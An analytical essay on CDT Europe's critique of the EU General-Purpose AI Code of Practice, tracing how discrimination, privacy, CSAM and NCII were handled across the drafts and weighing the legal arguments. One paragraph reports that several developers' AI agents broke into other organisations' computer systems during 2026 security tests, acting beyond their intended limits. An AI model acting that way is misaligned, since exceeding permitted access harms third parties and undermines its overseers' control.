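# CDT Europe's critique of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

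## The Code of Practice and how its list of risks changed

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary European Union document that sets out how companies that make general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can meet their duties under the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. GPAI models can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as the basis for many different products. Independent experts wrote the Code between October 2024 and July 2025, in three public drafts and a final version, while about 1,000 participants from industry, academia, government and civil society commented. One part of the Code lists the risks that makers of very advanced models must assess, and the choice of those risks was disputed.

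The Center for Democracy & Technology Europe, a Brussels organisation that defends human rights in technology policy, took part in the drafting. Laura Lazaro Cabrera, who leads its Equity and Data Programme, was a working-group member. CDT Europe (2024) objected in its submission on the first draft that the list of risks prioritised catastrophes of uncertain likelihood over harms that researchers had already documented. It objected more strongly in March 2025, when the third draft removed discrimination from the mandatory list. CDT Europe also wanted the list to cover privacy, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII).

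### Models, systems and systemic risk

The AI Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A GPAI model is a component that a company can build into such a system. For instance, a tool that screens job applications is a system, and the language model inside it often comes from a different company. The company that builds the tool on someone else's model is a downstream provider.

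According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), most of the Act's fundamental-rights duties apply to systems. Those duties don't apply to a system that poses neither a high risk nor a transparency risk under the Act, even if it contains one of the most powerful models on the market. This is why CDT Europe cared so much about the Code's commitments for model developers.

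All GPAI providers have duties on documentation and copyright, and providers of models "with systemic risk" have additional ones. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. In December 2024, the Commission wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a handful of companies were developing such models.

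The EU can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the computing-power threshold, partly because of how widely people use it. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, gave the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as an example. Judging by its developer's statements, R1 fell below the threshold, but the EU could still designate it because the criteria include the number of businesses and people using a model.

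Article 55 then imposes four duties on the provider. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) reprints them in full. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, along with their sources. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises GPAI models. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

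Article 55 does not name the risks in question. For that, a provider has to go back to two definitions.

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Under Article 3(64), a model has such capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced GPAI models. The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of harm, actual or reasonably foreseeable, to fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society as a whole. It must also be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

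The definition thus names fundamental rights, but it also requires that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, and some risks to fundamental rights may not meet that condition. A model that gives an amateur real help in designing a pathogen, when no weaker model could, poses a risk that meets the condition on any reading. A harder case is a model that marks down job applicants with foreign names, as weaker models also do. Whether that risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities depends on how strictly one reads the word, and on whether an advanced model's enormous reach can turn an old problem into a systemic one.

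### What signing the Code does for a provider

The artificialintelligenceact.eu *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers who don't sign the Code can show compliance with the AI Act by other appropriate methods. The Act's duties for these providers have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

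Signing the Code brings mostly practical benefits. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out that the Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, but no presumption that they conform to the Act. In the preamble to Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories already recognised that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act". Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues therefore overstated the Code's legal effect when they wrote that developers who follow it enjoy a "presumption of compliance".

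Under another clause of that preamble, a gap in the Code's commitments does not absolve a provider of its responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The duty in Article 55 therefore covers any risk that meets the definition in Article 3(65), whether or not the Code mentions it. The list still matters in practice, because a company that has signed the Code will look there first to learn what the regulator expects. CDT Europe made this point about the first draft, arguing that providers would put their effort into the risks it named even though the list was expressly non-exhaustive.

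### How the experts drafted the Code

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024 and opened the process on 30 September with an online plenary of nearly 1,000 people. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, the AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied. The selection criteria included having no financial interests. The chairs and vice-chairs drafted the Code, and participants commented on their drafts.

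The drafters divided the work among four groups. Working Group 1 handled transparency and copyright, which concern all GPAI providers. The other three dealt only with models with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald led the group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the one on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on governance.

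An initial consultation, which closed in September 2024, drew 427 submissions. The survey on the first draft drew 354, and the survey on the second drew 336. The comment periods were short. Participants had two weeks for the first draft, published on 14 November 2024, and just under four weeks, including the Christmas holidays, for the second, published on 19 December. They had until 30 March 2025 to comment on the third, published on 11 March.

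Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, beginning on 23 October 2024, on the grounds that the Code was mainly addressed to them. With the third draft, when one drafting round remained, the chairs announced additional workshops for civil society organisations and downstream industry (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025).

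For a time, it was also unclear whether the list belonged in the Code at all. Article 56 of the Act provides for a code that identifies the type and nature of systemic risks. But in a note in the drafters' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office said that parts of the list might fit better in its own guidelines, because systemic risk is a legal concept that has to mean the same thing for companies that don't sign the Code.

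### The list in the three drafts

Each draft had a mandatory list of risks and a second tier with weaker duties. The table shows both, with the wording that governed the second tier.

| Draft | Mandatory list | Second tier | Provider's duty for the second tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research and development; persuasion and manipulation; **large-scale discrimination** | Major accidents; large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance; other large-scale harm, including to fundamental rights. CSAM and NCII: an open question to participants | "May identify" further risks |
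| Second, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN risks; large-scale harmful manipulation; **large-scale illegal discrimination**; loss of human oversight | Infrastructure and reliability; privacy and surveillance; illegal or harmful content, including CSAM and NCII; other large-scale harm | "Commit to considering" them |
| Third, 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Public health, safety and security; fundamental rights, including **non-discrimination**, free expression, privacy, CSAM and NCII; society as a whole, including the environment and democratic processes | Consider "as appropriate"; select if reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities |

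The mandatory list shrank from six risks to five, then to four. The drafters first reorganized the list by folding automated AI research into loss of human oversight, then removed discrimination from it.

The first two drafts listed discrimination as a risk but defined it narrowly. The first draft put it last and covered only illegal discrimination on a large scale. The second draft added examples, such as using a model in high-stakes automated decisions about large numbers of people or passing discriminatory patterns from one model into many downstream products, and excluded intentional misuse. The third draft moved non-discrimination to Appendix 1.2, the optional list, because the drafters thought other laws and other parts of the AI Act were better suited to some of the risks they had dropped.

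The third draft still mentioned discrimination elsewhere. It listed "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that a provider had to treat as potential sources of systemic risk, and its description of harmful manipulation covered the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics. A provider could therefore encounter discrimination while assessing one of the four mandatory risks, but had no unconditional duty to assess it as a risk in itself.

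Privacy, CSAM and NCII were never on the mandatory list, so the third draft did not remove them from it. In the first draft, in November 2024, the drafters left providers free to identify large-scale privacy infringements as a further risk and asked participants how the Code should treat CSAM and NCII. In the second, in December, they committed signatories to consider all three. In the third, in March, they kept all three by name but attached a condition. This was a retreat from the second draft. Whether it was also a retreat from the first is harder to say, because providers had previously been allowed to add privacy to their assessments and now had to add it whenever the condition was met.

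That condition is in Measure II.3.1 of the third draft, under which signatories "shall additionally select" any other systemic risk that they can reasonably foresee, "provided that they are specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Critics usually call Appendix 1.2 "optional", which simplifies the text a little but fairly describes how the arrangement would probably have worked. The provider decided, in the first instance, whether a risk met the condition, and the drafters described the additional risks as ones that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The drafters used the word "optional" itself for something narrower, the duty to define risk tiers, which are graded levels of danger used to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

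The condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities comes from Article 3(65) of the Act, and the drafters had already used it in the second draft as one of the considerations behind their mandatory list. They encouraged signatories to apply it alongside others, such as whether international frameworks recognised the risk and whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it. Discrimination passed that test in December. By March, although the Act had not changed, the drafters had dropped the practical considerations and required every risk outside the mandatory four to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

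Risks on the mandatory list also carried heavier obligations. In the second draft, a provider had to define an unacceptable level for every systemic risk it identified. In the third, it had to do so only for the four mandatory risks, and it also had to make its best efforts to find quantitative indicators for them. If it selected discrimination or privacy, voluntarily or under the condition, it still had to write at least one scenario of how the harm could come about, analyse the risk and judge whether it was acceptable, but it did not have to define risk tiers. It also had to document its selection of risks in a report to the AI Office, so the regulator would at least see which risks it had chosen to assess. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 10 July 2025), kept the same four risks on the mandatory list.

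## CDT Europe on the first draft: documented harms before speculative ones

CDT Europe commented on the first draft in late November 2024, when discrimination was still on the mandatory list. The European Commission's feedback form limited each answer about the list to 500 characters but let participants upload longer documents. CDT Europe's comments were ten pages long, with about four pages on the choice of risks.

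CDT Europe mainly argued that providers have limited staff and money for safety work and will spend them on the risks named in the Code. If those risks are improbable, work on them displaces work on harms that are already happening. CDT Europe therefore asked the drafters to weigh the probability and severity of each risk explicitly and to set priorities based on the evidence. It did not ask them to delete any of the six listed risks.

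The argument applies to some providers more than others. CDT Europe was particularly worried about small companies and collaborative open-source projects. But the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* assumed that only a few providers would have models with systemic risk, and promised simpler ways for small companies to comply. The largest developers have the resources to work on both kinds of risk, though even they have a limited number of specialists.

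### Were the catastrophic risks speculative?

CDT Europe's objection on cyber offence and CBRN risks concerned marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. For example, a chatbot adds little if it repeats instructions that an amateur can find with a search engine. CDT Europe saw no clear evidence that "current or imminent models" added significant danger in either area, citing a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues and a report from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Both are about models that anyone can download, but the Code also covers closed models, so they don't fully support a claim about all advanced models.

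CDT Europe objected that "loss of control" and the idea that AI disinformation could destroy trust in the media were vague concepts. A provider that can't describe what losing control of a model would involve will struggle to test for it or to tell whether a safeguard works.

The evidence of harm to fundamental rights was firmer. CDT Europe cited studies that had found race-based medical advice, racial and gender bias in hiring, and prejudice against dialects in existing models. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EUs Code* (2025) later quoted the international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, on the same point. That report listed bias, privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery among the harms already well established.

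Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that took part in the drafting, made a similar critique. In *EU AI Act* (2024), its staff called loss of control speculative and CBRN risks remote. They considered discrimination and cyber offence better grounded, and disagreed with CDT Europe about the latter. They also suggested that the drafters chose these risks because several large developers had already built their safety policies around them and would accept them more readily in a voluntary code. Hugging Face had its own interest in the matter, since it serves many small and open-source developers and argued that the list favoured big companies.

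The drafters had good reason to list some risks for which the evidence was thin. Under Article 3(2) of the AI Act, a risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so an unlikely catastrophe can outweigh a common but lesser harm. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 1,000, even though the attack will probably never happen. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* accordingly calls for stricter measures for "uncertain risks of severe harm".

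The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* went further by invoking the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a possible serious harm before the science is complete. It also gave irreversibility and speed as considerations for choosing risks. For example, a pandemic can't be undone, whereas an employer can fix a biased hiring tool, though too late for some applicants. Because the Code was meant for models released in 2025 and later, evidence about 2024 models could not settle which risks belonged on the list.

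These points don't fully answer CDT Europe's objection. The calculation above needs a probability, and if experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, it can be used to justify almost any priority. CDT Europe complained that the drafters weighed probability against severity only implicitly, based on "uncertain predictions" about how bad a catastrophe might be. In the second draft, the drafters explained their considerations in more detail but didn't estimate the probability or severity of any risk.

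Later evidence on biological risk is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The models dated from mid-2025, within a year of CDT Europe's submission, so the result supports its claim about "current or imminent models". It is weaker evidence about trained biologists or the much stronger models that followed.

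Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since become more cautious about its own products. It has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known types and a higher one for novel types. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with this judgment but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. A developer's decision to treat a model as dangerous is weaker evidence than a trial, but it concerns a far more recent model.

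The other two risks look much less speculative than they did in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have acknowledged that their AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests in 2026. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they are evidence of offensive cyber capability and of agents acting outside the limits their developers intended. They weaken CDT Europe's case for putting such risks last much more than they weaken its case for adding other risks.

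### The changes CDT Europe wanted

CDT Europe wanted the Code to define the risk of discrimination more broadly than the drafters' "large-scale illegal discrimination". It considered "large-scale" unnecessary, because the AI Act already assumes that companies will deploy GPAI models widely. The phrase could also lead providers to neglect discrimination against small minorities, whom the right to non-discrimination most needs to protect. This second point is stronger, because a model can spread the same bias through thousands of products and still harm only a small group, which a provider counting victims might overlook.

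CDT Europe objected to the word "illegal" partly because nobody yet knew how anti-discrimination law applied to GPAI models, and a provider unsure of the law might test only for the clearest violations. EU law also protects a limited set of characteristics, and European equality bodies had explored adding others, such as socio-economic status and health. CDT Europe noted that the AI Act prohibits some systems that exploit people's social or economic situation, and that the drafters had not limited the other risks to illegal conduct.

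CDT Europe proposed replacing the drafters' wording with a risk of bias and discrimination in any highly consequential decision. It borrowed the test from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has special rules for automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. CDT Europe cited Article 20, but the wording comes from Article 22. The change would extend coverage to, for instance, a model that ranks loan applicants lower because they live in a poor district, whether or not a court would find the practice illegal.

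Hugging Face took discrimination seriously but argued that a developer may find such risks hard to measure before anyone has built a product on its model, because whether a model discriminates depends a great deal on where a company uses it.

CDT Europe also asked for CSAM and NCII to be added to the list. Researchers had found CSAM in training datasets, and models trained on those datasets could produce more of it. Platforms' existing detection methods worked mainly on known images, because the software compares a file's digital fingerprint with those in a database, and a newly generated image has no match there. For NCII, CDT Europe pointed to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which treats gender-based violence as a systemic risk for the largest platforms. It argued that developers of models that generate such images should have to address the same risk.

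On privacy, CDT Europe argued that developers collect training data from the web indiscriminately, including sensitive personal data, usually without the knowledge of the people concerned. Trained models can then memorise and reproduce some of this data. CDT Europe cited research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showing that memorisation increases with a model's capacity. This linked privacy directly to high-impact capabilities, as the Act's definition of systemic risk requires. CDT Europe offered no comparable evidence that discrimination gets worse as models improve.

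Mass surveillance was the weakest addition by CDT Europe's own standard. CDT Europe reasoned that models could process personal data on a large scale because they learn facts about people from many sources, but it cited no case of anyone using a GPAI model for mass surveillance. It also overstated the gap in the draft when it wrote that severe risks from privacy invasions and sexually abusive content were "left unaddressed", since the drafters had raised both, though outside the mandatory list.

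Finally, CDT Europe asked the drafters to list the risks from least to most speculative, or to make clear that the order did not matter. The draft listed cyber offence and CBRN risks first and discrimination last, which providers might read as a ranking.

### Free expression and open models

CDT Europe warned that vague definitions of risk could also harm free expression. Vaccine research can involve analysis similar to that used to develop biological weapons, and every election campaign tries to persuade people. What counts as disinformation often depends on the politics of the person judging it. A provider anxious to comply might therefore block legitimate research and speech. CDT Europe wanted narrower definitions, and safeguards based on users' behaviour instead of content filtering. It also cautioned that its own proposals on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery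 could obstruct sex education if implemented crudely.

This partly conflicts with its request for a broader discrimination risk. CDT Europe argued that discrimination should not be the only risk limited to illegal conduct, but the same inconsistency could also support limiting the other risks to illegal conduct. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the discrimination risk covers only consequential decisions, as CDT Europe proposed, because a bank that rejects a loan application is not exercising free speech. They conflict again when a developer tries to reduce bias in the model as a whole, because the same changes affect what it writes about politics or religion.

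CDT Europe wanted downstream providers to receive documentation that the first draft reserved for the authorities. This included information about how the developer had designed and trained the model, how it had looked for bias in the data, and what its tests had found. A company building a recruitment tool needs to know whether anyone has tested the underlying model for bias. CDT Europe also asked developers to record what they had done about problems in their data and to explain why they had chosen particular tests.

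CDT Europe's comments on open-source models, by contrast, argued for lighter duties. The AI Act requires providers to disclose any acceptable use policy, which tells users what they may not do with a model. The drafters had written as though every provider must have one. CDT Europe objected that the duty to disclose a policy does not require providers to adopt one, and that most open-source licences deliberately place no restrictions on use. It also asked which licences would qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions, and questioned the value of strict security for model files that a developer intends to publish anyway.

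In *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the Washington think tank CSIS described the first draft as balanced and predicted that civil society would push for stricter measures. CDT Europe did so on discrimination and documentation, but it wanted less demanding requirements for open-source models.

### How the second draft compares

The drafters published their second draft three weeks after the deadline for comments on the first. Some of the new text matched CDT Europe's requests, but the drafters added none of its proposed risks to the mandatory list.

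| CDT Europe's request | What the drafters wrote in the second draft |
|---|---|
| Drop "large-scale" and "illegal" from the discrimination risk | Kept both words |
| Cover any highly consequential decision | Gave high-stakes automated decisions as an example, within the same limits |
| Add CSAM, NCII, privacy invasion and mass surveillance | Left them off the mandatory list, but committed signatories to consider them |
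| Order the list by evidence, or disclaim any ranking | Did neither; discrimination moved from last of six to fourth of five |
| Protect research and free expression | Added notes protecting legitimate research under CBRN risks and lawful expression under discrimination |
| Give downstream providers details of design, training and testing | Kept these for the authorities |
| Record what developers do about problems in their data | Added this for bias, personal data, CSAM and NCII, but only for the authorities |
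| Require no acceptable use policy from open-source providers | Kept the policy's "essential elements", but exempted qualifying open-source models without systemic risk from the documentation duties |

The text does not show whether CDT Europe influenced any of this. The Commission kept the responses to the first draft confidential, and other participants had asked for similar things. The drafters also warned, in their opening statement to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that they might not yet have reached the parts they left unchanged.

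The text matched CDT Europe's submission only selectively, as the notes on research and expression show. CDT Europe had asked for narrower definitions of persuasion and disinformation so that measures against them would not restrict speech. The drafters narrowed that risk to "harmful manipulation", but they put their explicit protection for lawful expression under discrimination, the one risk that CDT Europe had wanted to broaden.

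Other groups still considered the coverage of fundamental rights too weak. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked the drafters to recognise "violations of fundamental rights at scale" as a separate systemic risk. It also counted 30 uses of the phrase "are encouraged" in the second draft and wanted firm requirements instead.

Web searches found no published comment by CDT Europe on the second draft, though it may have responded to the confidential survey. Its next known public statement came on 18 March 2025, a week after the drafters removed discrimination from the mandatory list.

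## The third draft: should assessing fundamental-rights risks be optional?

In its paper of 18 March 2025, CDT Europe argued that the drafters had misread the AI Act and that other laws would not protect the rights they had moved to the optional list. By the end of the month, negotiators of the Act and a group of civil society organisations had each sent similar complaints in letters to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission Vice-President.

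### The drafters' reasons

The drafters' main reason was legal. In a note in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they wrote that they had "sharpened" the mandatory list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The phrase comes from Article 3(65), and a voluntary code cannot extend the law. The European Commission likewise states in its questions and answers on the final version that the Code adds nothing to providers' existing obligations.

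In July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs of the three safety groups defended this reading again in a statement, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, a vice-chair's website about the Code. They called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition. While drafting, they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the safety rules.

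The drafters also thought that some of the risks they had dropped, though serious, were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's chapters on AI systems, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). This has a practical logic because a company that builds a recruitment tool knows which jobs it is for and who applies, and can test it on realistic applications, while the developer of the underlying model may not know that the tool exists.

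The drafters' last reason was feasibility. They wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using", according to quotations from their published explainer in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). This joint letter came from sixteen organisations and individuals, including CDT Europe. Feasibility matters because signing the code is voluntary, and a longer list might have led some developers to stay out.

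Critics suspected that the drafters had given in to industry. Signatories of the joint letter feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to cut the Code down to win signatures. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues reported that a participant in a 24 March workshop had spoken of reducing requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. One anonymous remark is weak evidence of the drafters' motives. They openly cut some paperwork after providers complained, but they gave no such reason for shortening the list of risks.

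### What "specific to" means

CDT Europe objected that the drafters required a direct causal link between a model's advanced capabilities and each risk. It thought scale should be enough, because many companies will probably build on a model powerful enough to fall under the systemic-risk rules, and such a model can spread an existing problem such as discrimination much further than a weaker one could.

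CDT Europe found support in several other parts of the Act. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy, and links systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Recital 111 calls the thresholds used to classify models "strong predictors" of the models' capabilities and associated risks. Providers must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 41, the Commission can write its own rules if technical standards neglect those rights. CDT Europe found it "perplexing" that the Code could neglect fundamental rights.

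In their letter of 25 March, the European Parliament's negotiators and a representative of the Spanish Council presidency, which had led the talks for the member states, maintained that they had never intended to make assessing these risks voluntary. They argued that the drafters had confused the test for which models the rules cover with the question of which risks those models' providers must assess. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues endorsed the letter, adding that risks to rights can result simply from a model's large-scale adoption. The two groups were linked, since Caroli had worked for one of the negotiators, Brando Benifei, for ten years.

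The drafters had the better argument on the wording of the law. Under Article 3(65), reach is one reason why a risk may have a significant impact on the EU market. The risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and that requirement would be redundant if reach alone were enough. Recitals help courts interpret an article but can't override it, and a letter that some negotiators wrote after the Act passed carries even less weight. The duty to report serious incidents does show that the systemic-risk rules cover fundamental rights, but reporting a harm is different from assessing every such risk in advance.

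However, the wording leaves it unclear which risks belong on the list. "Specific to" could mean that only the most advanced models pose the risk, or that their capabilities make it substantially worse. Harmful manipulation would probably fail the stricter test, because weaker models can also write persuasive messages and help with fraud. Including it is easier to justify under the looser test, because more capable models may manipulate people more effectively. Discrimination would also pass that test if it gets worse as models become more capable.

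In their July statement, the drafters asked the Commission to state clearly that it interprets the systemic-risk duties as covering only risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

### Does bias get worse as models improve?

In 2024, CDT Europe cited prejudice against dialects as an existing harm. In March 2025, it used research on the same subject to argue that discrimination can arise from high-impact capabilities, a criterion the drafters themselves had used.

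The research was *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. They gave GPT-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other language models short texts in African American English and Standard American English, and asked about each writer without mentioning race. The models associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs.

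The researchers also invented criminal cases in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When asked for a sentence for murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% of cases with Standard American English.

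Larger models understood the dialect better and showed less prejudice when a prompt mentioned Black people openly, but more when the dialect was the only clue. Training on human feedback, a common way to make models behave better, did not remove this hidden prejudice. A developer that tested only for openly racist answers could therefore miss an increase in hidden bias and conclude that its model had improved.

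This supports CDT Europe if a risk counts as specific to high-impact capabilities when those capabilities make it worse, but not under the stricter meaning, because the smaller models were prejudiced too. The study covers only American dialects and artificial decisions. Its newest model dates from 2023, and developers have changed their training methods since. Size is also an imperfect measure of capability. The results are a good reason for developers to test for hidden bias, but they don't show that discrimination in general increases with capability.

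### Who would check a biased model?

Suppose a powerful model gives lower rankings to job applicants with foreign names. One company builds it into a tool for screening CVs, and another builds it into an ordinary chatbot. The AI Act classifies the screening tool as high-risk, but not the chatbot. The table shows the main duties that would apply to each product under the Act and the third draft.

| Who | CV-screening tool | Ordinary chatbot |
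|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Assesses discrimination if it is specific to high-impact capabilities; documents how it looked for bias | The same |
| Company that builds the product | Manages risks to fundamental rights; examines its data for bias | Tells people that they are talking to an AI system |
| Organisation that uses the product | Assigns people to oversee the tool; public bodies also assess its impact on fundamental rights | No specific duty to look for bias |

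The chatbot example supports CDT Europe's case more strongly. A manager could paste ten CVs into the chatbot and ask for the best three, yet nobody in the right-hand column has an unconditional duty under the Act to find out whether the model is biased. This use might give the manager's company the duties of a high-risk provider, but many companies would not realise this.

CDT Europe thought that even the CV-screening tool would not be properly checked. Article 9 of the Act requires the tool's provider to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. CDT Europe reasoned that bias in the model would fall outside this duty, since redesigning the tool would probably not change the model.

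This understates what a downstream provider can do. It can choose a different model, hide names and addresses before the model reads a CV, or train the model further for the task. It can also submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the rankings. These measures can make the tool fairer even if the original model stays the same. But removing a name doesn't remove the writing style that revealed a person's background in the dialect study.

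CDT Europe also read Article 10, on data governance, too narrowly when it wrote that the duty to look for bias in data applies only if the same company provides both the model and the high-risk system. A downstream provider that trains the model further must examine the data it uses, and one that does no training must still examine its test data. Downstream providers usually can't examine the developer's original training data, though. CDT Europe was right that the separate fundamental-rights impact assessment covers few private companies, so most private employers could use the tool without one.

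Downstream providers also depend on information from the developer. As in the second draft, developers had to document how they looked for bias but did not have to share this with downstream providers. A more general clause covered any additional information that those providers need to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. CDT Europe doubted that developers would share much under this clause unless the Code compelled them. However, signatories do commit to the clause, and Article 53 of the Act contains a similar duty. In Zacherl's copy of the final version, signatories normally have 14 days to answer requests for such information, subject to protection for trade secrets.

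There is still a case for checking the model before it reaches other companies, because otherwise hundreds of downstream providers might repeat a test that the developer could run once, and the smallest might not run it at all. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared GPAI models to car engines in her response to the third draft. Regulators set safety standards for an engine instead of separately certifying every car that contains it. The comparison works well for faults that products inherit from the model, but less well for discrimination that depends on how an employer uses the tool.

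Equality law strengthens the drafters' case on recruitment, though neither CDT Europe's paper nor the drafters' note discusses it. EU directives prohibit employers from discriminating on grounds of sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. They also cover indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. An applicant doesn't have to prove intent. Once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none.

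These laws apply mainly after harm has occurred, and rejected applicants seldom learn how a tool ranked them. The laws also place responsibility on the employer, while the developer may have supplied the same model to many other employers. An assessment by the developer could therefore help even in recruitment, where existing law is relatively strong.

### Privacy and platform laws

The GDPR already requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and to use no more than they need. CDT Europe objected that nobody yet knew exactly how these duties applied to AI models. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, explained in a December 2024 opinion when a model might count as anonymous and so fall outside the GDPR. But regulators would have to judge each model separately, and the board's list of protective measures was neither binding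 nor complete.

CDT Europe wanted the Code to turn those measures into common practice. It complained that nothing in the third draft made developers minimise their use of personal data. That is a good argument for clearer guidance, but it doesn't show a gap in the law, since the GDPR already imposes this duty. The drafters had better reason to rely on other laws for privacy than for discrimination by an ordinary chatbot.

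The DSA fits less well because its duty to assess risks to fundamental rights applies only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. A developer would be covered only if it ran such a service and used its model there. Recital 118 of the AI Act allows for systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover. CDT Europe also cited an early civil society analysis that found platforms' first risk reports focused more on harm caused by users than on the design of the platforms' own services.

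The DMA offers the least protection. It is mainly a competition law for "gatekeepers", very large companies that the Commission designates, and some GPAI developers are not among them. It regulates gatekeepers' core platform services and contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

The best argument for giving developers a duty concerning child sexual abuse material is that they control the training data. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues pointed to LAION-5B, a large public dataset in which outside researchers had found such images. The researchers could search it only because it was open, whereas most developers keep their training data private. Downstream providers can block some harmful requests, but they can't remove images from a dataset they have never seen.

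### What optional status removed

The most important practical loss was the duty to set risk tiers, including one the developer considered unacceptable. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the example of a model that can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation. A developer would have to explain how it would reduce the danger and when it would stop developing or releasing the model. CDT Europe welcomed these red lines and wanted them for fundamental rights too.

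The drafters made tiers optional for other risks because participants had told them that tiers might not always be appropriate. This is plausible for something as diffuse as harm to democracy, but discrimination is easier to measure. A developer could test how often a model gives different rankings to CVs that differ only in the name, and set a maximum acceptable rate. Choosing that maximum would be difficult, and a model that passed the test for office jobs might still fail it for nursing.

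Making the assessment of fundamental-rights risks optional also weakened outside scrutiny. With some exceptions, the third draft required independent assessors to examine a model before its release, but only for the risks the developer had identified. If the developer left out discrimination, the assessors didn't have to examine it or question the omission. After release, developers had to give independent researchers free access for work "related to systemic risks". A developer that didn't regard bias as a systemic risk could argue that research on bias didn't qualify.

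The public would also learn less under the third draft, which required developers to publish their safety frameworks and model reports only where this was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. CDT Europe objected to this change but understated it, writing that the second draft had "encouraged" publication. According to the drafters, the second draft had required publication, with redactions.

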